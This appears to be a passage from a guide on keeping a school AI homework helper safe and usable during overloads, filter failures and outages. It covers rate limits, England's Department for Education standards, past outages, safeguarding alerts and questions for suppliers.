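Suppose the helper allows 20 requests per minute from each address, which is plenty for a family. If a class of 30 sharing one address asks its first questions within a minute, the helper rejects 10 of them. If ten classes at that address start together and send 300 questions over two minutes, it accepts 40 and rejects 260. Retries then use up part of the next minute's allowance. One pupil who clicks "send" 20 times can lock out everybody else for the rest of that minute. If the helper also blocks an address for ten minutes after it exceeds the limit, each class loses a fifth of a 50-minute lesson.

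Once pupils have logged in, the helper can limit questions by account instead of by address, for example to 30 an hour per pupil. Before login, only the address is available, so each school needs its own login allowance, based on its number of pupils. A school of 1,000 may need about 8 logins per second at the start of the day.

The operator may not control every limit. A hosting company's protection against denial of service can also mistake a school's traffic for an attack, since it may all come from one address. Automated protection similarly dropped legitimate traffic during OpenAI's July outage. A load test that sends questions from hundreds of addresses would miss this fault, so part of the test should use a single address.

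### Mischief, distress and dependence

Some pupils test limits for fun, and a prompt that gets past the filter can spread through a whole year group in one lunch break. Pupils who attack a school's AI tool therefore have plenty of time and help, even if none of them has much skill. In the IFF Research survey, 10% of IT leads reported that students had used devices, networks or servers without permission in the past year, though this figure includes accidental use.

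Other pupils may tell a homework tool about abuse, an eating disorder or thoughts of suicide. A lost message can therefore do more harm in a school than in an office, because it may have been the only sign that a child needed help.

Some pupils also depend on a tool to take part in the lesson. A pupil who cannot read print might use the helper to read passages aloud, and if it failed, she could not use a scanned textbook page instead. About 60% of primary teachers and 59% of secondary teachers told IFF Research that they had access to assistive technology devices. The survey did not cover special schools, where pupils probably rely more on such tools.

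When something breaks, there may be nobody on site who can fix it. Only 23% of primary schools managed their own technical support staff, compared with 70% of secondaries. Most primaries (63%) used an outside company, and a tenth of those had a contract for five hours a month or less. Of those who answered as a primary school's IT lead, 21% were subject leaders for computing. A fallback that a technician has to switch on would therefore be of little use in many primary schools.

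### What the Department for Education's standards cover

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, last updated on January 19, 2026, sets out product safety standards for AI tools in English schools and colleges. The standards are guidance, mainly for developers and suppliers. Some apply to companies further up the supply chain, but the supplier that deals with the school is responsible for making sure those companies meet them. If the homework helper uses another company's filter, and that filter lets text through when it fails, the helper's operator has to deal with the problem.

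The security standard includes "safe operation under various conditions, including unexpected changes and adversarial attacks". That could cover a surge in pupils using the tool, a failed server or a latency attack. However, the standard's detailed expectations concern jailbreaking, unauthorised modifications, permissions, updates, testing and passwords. The table lists the main provisions beside the questions they leave to the supplier.

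| Subject | What the standards expect | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Works throughout a conversation, on any device, and suits the pupil's age and needs | What a pupil sees when the filter is down |
| Jailbreaking | "Robust protection" | The attacker's skill, the number of attempts and the pass mark |
| New versions and models | Sufficient safety testing before release | How much testing is sufficient, and whether it includes the fallback path |
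| Safeguarding alerts | Go to a confirmed contact within an agreed time | A second route if the first fails |
| Time limits | End the session until a teacher or administrator resets it | How a pupil in distress gets help after that |
| Safe operation | Continues under unexpected changes and attacks | Load, response time, availability and recovery time |

The standards do not specify how many pupils a tool must serve, how quickly it must respond or how often it may be unavailable. They also do not define a degraded mode or set a rule for when a filter fails. They arguably rule out failing open, which would let unfiltered answers through, because a tool for pupils must "effectively and reliably" keep them from harmful content. A supplier could reply that a filter that works 99.5% of the time is reliable. Even on the strict reading, the supplier must decide what pupils see in place of a withheld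 answer.

Some of the rules also limit which fallbacks are acceptable. A tool should start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a real attempt. A helper that falls back on a textbook page with the worked answer at the bottom breaks that rule. A smaller model may also fail to withhold the answer, even if it gets just as many questions right. The operator therefore has to test how each fallback teaches as well as how accurate it is.

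The time limits could also shut out a distressed pupil at eleven at night, when no teacher is there to reset them. The Department for Education lists night-time use and repeated refusal to end a session among the possible signs of distress. The page that ends the session should therefore show a helpline number, and the tool should send any alert before it closes the chat.

What the standards mean in practice is still being worked out. The department is preparing an online resource with researchers at the University of Oxford, and the university's *Call for Submissions* invites visual examples of how the standards might apply to imagined products. An example of a filter failing during a lesson would be useful.

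### Cyber security standards and American guidance

AI products should also be compatible with England's cyber security standards for schools. These require regular security updates, more than a password to protect accounts with sensitive data, and access that matches each person's role. The Department for Education expects schools themselves to work towards a longer list of requirements by 2030. They should assess their risks yearly with a review each term, train staff and students, use a firewall, have a backup plan and report attacks. According to the department's *Updates*, schools should also include digital technology in their disaster recovery and business continuity plans.

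These measures help most with data that the school holds. A backup can restore coursework after an attack, but not an AI model that another company runs, so the continuity plan has to state how the school will manage without that model. Most schools are also some way from meeting the department's digital and technology standards. IFF Research found that 20% of schools knew of the full set and met all of them, up from 11% two years earlier.

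US guidance focuses more on who does what during an outage. edCircuit describes a continuity guide from CoSN, a professional association for school technology leaders. The guide advises districts to decide in advance who can activate their continuity plan, which events trigger it and which systems are critical. It puts people's safety before restoring any system. Because it is a planning method for districts, it does not specify how much load a supplier's product must withstand either.

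A small school could apply the same method to the helper in a few lines. For example, after five minutes without a working chat, any teacher may stop using it in class, and the deputy head decides whether to postpone an assessment. Without such a rule, thirty pupils can spend most of a lesson refreshing a page because nobody has decided to stop using the helper.

### How often technology fails in schools

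Official figures suggest that attacks on schools are common but that few involve denial of service. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), conducted for the government's technology department, reports on telephone interviews with 273 primary and 222 secondary state schools across the UK between August and December 2025. Of these, 49% of the primaries and 73% of the secondaries had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Nearly all of those schools had received fraudulent messages.

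Of the schools that had identified an attack, 3% of primaries and 7% of secondaries reported denial of service, or about 1.5% of all primaries and 5% of all secondaries in the survey. Students had gained unauthorised access to files or networks in 1% of the primaries and 10% of the secondaries that had identified an attack.

These shares are based on few cases. The 7% represents about 11 schools, and the uncertainty from sampling alone is about 4 percentage points either way. DSIT did not weight the sample and warns that schools can report only the attacks they notice. The survey also covers only attacks on the schools themselves. If somebody overloaded the homework helper, several hundred schools would lose access to it, but most would have no reason to record an attack. Colleges and universities may give some idea of what larger institutions face. Of those that identified any attack, 49%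 reported denial of service, up from 36% a year earlier.

Ordinary faults disrupt more lessons. *Most lessons disrupted by wifi and technical issues* (Whittaker, December 1, 2026) reports a survey by Edurio, which surveys staff, pupils and parents for schools. Most teachers said technical issues disrupted their work or lessons, and wifi was the most common problem. The measure is broad, since a frozen whiteboard and a lost lesson both count as disruption. Teachers at schools that pay for surveys may also differ from other teachers.

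An older poll supports this. Teacher Tapp (2024), an app that asks more than 11,000 teachers daily questions, found that 46% lacked reliable wifi across their school. On any given day, over a third said technology had failed them.

The next table gives figures from IFF Research on how well schools had prepared for such failures.

| Preparation | Primary schools | Secondary schools |
|---|---|---|
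| Second broadband connection | 15% | 60% |
| Emergency power for the main network equipment | 36% | 83% |
| Recovery plan for a cyber attack | 64% | 79% |
| Test of cyber attack plans at least once a year | 28% | 41% |

The figures come from 237 primary and 252 secondary IT leads, some of whom did not know the answer. They may be too favourable, because researchers recruited 73 of the 489 through an open link on Edugeek, where people interested in school technology are likely to be overrepresented. Even so, most primary schools had no second internet connection, so one cut cable can leave them without an AI tool that is otherwise working.

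Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, reports in *Schools show improved cyber training rates but recovery times slow* that the share of teachers with cyber security training rose from 61% to 72% in a year, but that schools struggled to recover quickly from attacks. One of its concerns is coursework that a school cannot restore.

### When Microsoft and Amazon went down

A Microsoft outage in November 2026 began on a Thursday evening and continued into the next school day. *Schools, DfE and Ofsted hit by global Microsoft outage* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reported major communication problems at schools across England, the Department for Education, Ofqual and the schools inspectorate Ofsted. The outage affected Outlook email, Teams messaging and the AI tool Copilot. Ofsted could not receive email and asked people to phone about urgent matters. In the US, Education Week's *Microsoft Outage Shows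 Risks of Relying on a Single Tech Provider* (2026) noted multiple reports of schools losing their communications.

A school that used Copilot in lessons and Outlook for everything else lost the AI tool and its usual way of telling staff about the outage at the same time. Any safeguarding alert sent only through Outlook or Teams might also have failed to arrive. The product standards would not have prevented this, because a single confirmed email address meets their expectation about contact details.

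An outage at Amazon Web Services on October 20, 2025 disrupted teaching. Langreo (2025), in *AWS Outage Hit Schools Hard*, reports that Amazon fixed the original problem by 6 a.m. Eastern time, but most services did not return to normal until well after the school day. At a junior high school in Joliet, Illinois, the single login system failed, so pupils could not open any of their learning software. A Michigan district lost its web filter and an online assessment tool, among other systems. The Joliet school's visitor screening also stopped working, and the school failed closed by admitting only people who had visited before.

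Teachers turned to books and workbooks. The principal in Joliet pointed out that a lesson put together in a hurry may suit the pupils less well than the planned one. In San Antonio, Texas, the district requires teachers to have five days of lesson plans on paper, and at least one principal holds sessions without any technology. A technology chief in Tennessee said such outages were too rare for the district to spend much of its limited training time on them.

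After the November outages, school technology experts warned again that they expected the failures in other industries to spread to schools, as Langreo (2026) reported on December 4 in *Schools Must Plan Now for the Next Big Tech Outage, Experts Warn*. On the same day, Tes' *How prepared are schools for a national emergency?* (2026) covered new government guidance that asks English schools to prepare for national power cuts and for pupils having to stay overnight.

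In Education Week (2024), a consultant suggested that schools ask what a classroom looks like on the third day without internet. Many teachers can improvise for an hour, but by the third day they need marked work, attendance records and a way to reach parents. In a later tip sheet, Education Week (2026) advises staff to be ready to abandon a plan that does not fit the situation.

### A safe degraded mode for the homework helper

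The helper needs a different response to each kind of failure, because different things should stop when too many pupils use it than when its filter breaks.

| Problem | What stops | What pupils still have |
|---|---|---|
| Mild overload | Extra exercises and pictures; teachers' long jobs wait | Normal hints |
| Severe overload | New conversations with the model | Approved textbook pages without answers |
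| Main model down | The main model | The smaller model, with the same filters and a notice |
| Filter down, or slower than 2 seconds | All pupil chat | A menu of textbook pages and a help page |
| Login down | Chat and saved work | The same menu and help page |
| School internet down | Everything online | A paper pack |

During an overload, the helper first drops what pupils will miss least and keeps some capacity for pupils who cannot use the fallback. If 2% of the 6,000 pupils rely on the helper to read or simplify text, they send about one question per second at the start of a lesson. Reserving 2 of the 50 questions per second for them would cover twice that.

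The helper also has to check each message for signs of distress before it turns anyone away. If it rejects surplus messages unchecked, a pupil who writes that she wants to hurt herself gets the same "busy" page as everyone else. A small classifier can check every message even when the main model has no capacity to answer. The classifier needs its own processors and has to pass the load test at 50 messages per second, or it will fail in the same surge as the main model.

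When the filter fails, all pupil chat should stop. The earlier comparison of failing open and closed favoured this for the most serious harms, and the case is stronger in a classroom. A pupil who notices that the filter is off can tell thirty others within a minute, so the share of harmful requests would rise quickly. The same filter may also recognise distress. If so, a pupil who disclosed abuse in a chat box that still accepted messages would alert nobody. The helper should remove the box and let pupils choose textbook pages from a menu.

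If 50 messages arrive per second and the helper waits 2 seconds for the filter before stopping chat, about 100 messages will be unchecked when chat stops. The helper should withhold its answers, store the messages and check them when the filter is working again. A disclosure among them will then still reach a member of staff, although late.

Teachers can keep using the model to plan lessons while the filter is down, provided the screen shows that it is down. An adult reads the model's output before any pupil does, and the department's filtering standard covers only products for learners.

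### Getting a safeguarding alert through

In English schools, the designated safeguarding lead is the member of staff responsible for child protection. The helper should send alerts to the lead through a small separate service with its own queue. The service saves each alert as soon as the classifier flags a message, before the model writes a reply, so a model crash cannot erase it. It then sends the alert by text message and email, and phones a deputy if nobody confirms it within ten minutes.

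When an alert system breaks, staff receive no alerts, just as they would on a day when no pupil was in trouble. The helper can send a test alert every morning and phone the school office if nobody confirms it. With this check, staff would have discovered the Microsoft outage before the first lesson instead of after a missed message.

Pupils will also set off alerts as a joke. If everyone in a class of 30 types something alarming, the safeguarding lead receives 30 alerts in a minute. A cap of 20 per school would reduce the number of alerts but could also discard a real one. Grouping repeated alerts from the same pupil is safer, because the first alert from every pupil still arrives.

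The standards leave the school and the supplier to agree how quickly alerts must arrive. For a homework tool, that agreement has to cover evenings and weekends, when the safeguarding lead may be asleep or away. If nobody is on duty, the help page should say so plainly and list a helpline that is open.

### What the teacher does in the meantime

After five minutes without the helper, the teacher hands out a paper version of the task, with large print for the pupils who need it. A pupil who depends on having text read aloud might get a recording on a device that works offline, or an adult might read with her. The school can prepare these materials for the lessons that rely most on the helper and use ordinary textbooks for the rest.

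Pupils should not switch to their own accounts on a public chatbot. Those accounts lack the school's filters and do not alert its staff, so switching would undo the protection that stopping the chat provided. Pupils are likely to think of this quickly, so the teacher needs to mention it at the start. The teacher also notes the time and what happened, because the supplier's status page may not record a fault that affected only one school.

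### What 99.9% availability allows

Suppliers often express reliability as a percentage. A school year of 190 seven-hour days, counting some time before and after lessons, has 1,330 hours. At 99.9% availability, the helper could be down for 0.1% of that time, or about 80 minutes. The supplier would meet its promise whether the downtime came as 80 separate one-minute breaks, which would hardly matter, or all fell during one assessment.

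The promise is weaker if the supplier counts every hour of the year, because the allowed downtime is then 8.76 hours, more than a whole school day. Overloads will tend to occur in school time, since nights and holidays are quiet. If all the allowed downtime fell in school hours, availability during those hours would be 99.3%. Suppliers commonly count only part of a partial outage, which would allow still more disruption.

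Pupils may lose more time to outages in the school's own network than to the supplier's. If a classroom's wifi worked 98% of the time, it would be down for almost 27 hours a year, 20 times the supplier's 80 minutes. Fixing the wifi would then achieve more than paying for an extra decimal place of availability.

For assessments, a limit on the length of any single interruption is more useful than an annual uptime percentage. The AI tool should also save each pupil's answers on the device as she types, so that an interruption delays her but does not erase her work. The teacher needs a paper copy of the questions and should decide beforehand when to add time and when to postpone.

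### Questions for a supplier

Suppliers have begun to publish advice on what schools should ask. *Choosing AI for your school?* (Urquhart, 2026), written for Oak National Academy, which offers a free lesson-planning assistant, suggests questions about filtering, accuracy, data protection, governance and emotional influence. These are worth asking, but none concerns overload or an outage. A primary school with a few hours of technical support a month cannot run its own tests, but it can ask the supplier to switch off the filter on a test account during the sales meeting and watch what appears on the screen.

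The following questions cover the rest:

1. How many pupils can send a first question within two minutes, all from one address, before answers take longer than 20 seconds? When did you last test this?
2. Which limits do you, your model provider and your hosting company apply to one address, and whom do we phone if they lock out a class?
3. If the safety filter stops or slows down in the middle of an answer, what does the pupil see, and after how many seconds?
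4. Which models might answer our pupils, including fallbacks? Did you test each one for jailbreaks, for its replies to a child in distress and for giving hints before answers?
5. Which features stop first when you are overloaded, and what remains for a pupil who needs text read aloud?
6. How does a safeguarding alert reach us when our email is down, and what happens if nobody confirms it?
7. What do you do with messages that pupils sent while the filter or the alerts were not working?
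8. Does your availability figure cover school hours or the whole year, and how do you count partial outages? How long was your longest interruption during school hours last year?
9. Which companies do you rely on for login, hosting and models, and does your backup rely on any of the same ones?
10. If the tool fails during an assessment, how much of a pupil's work survives, and how does the teacher get it back?
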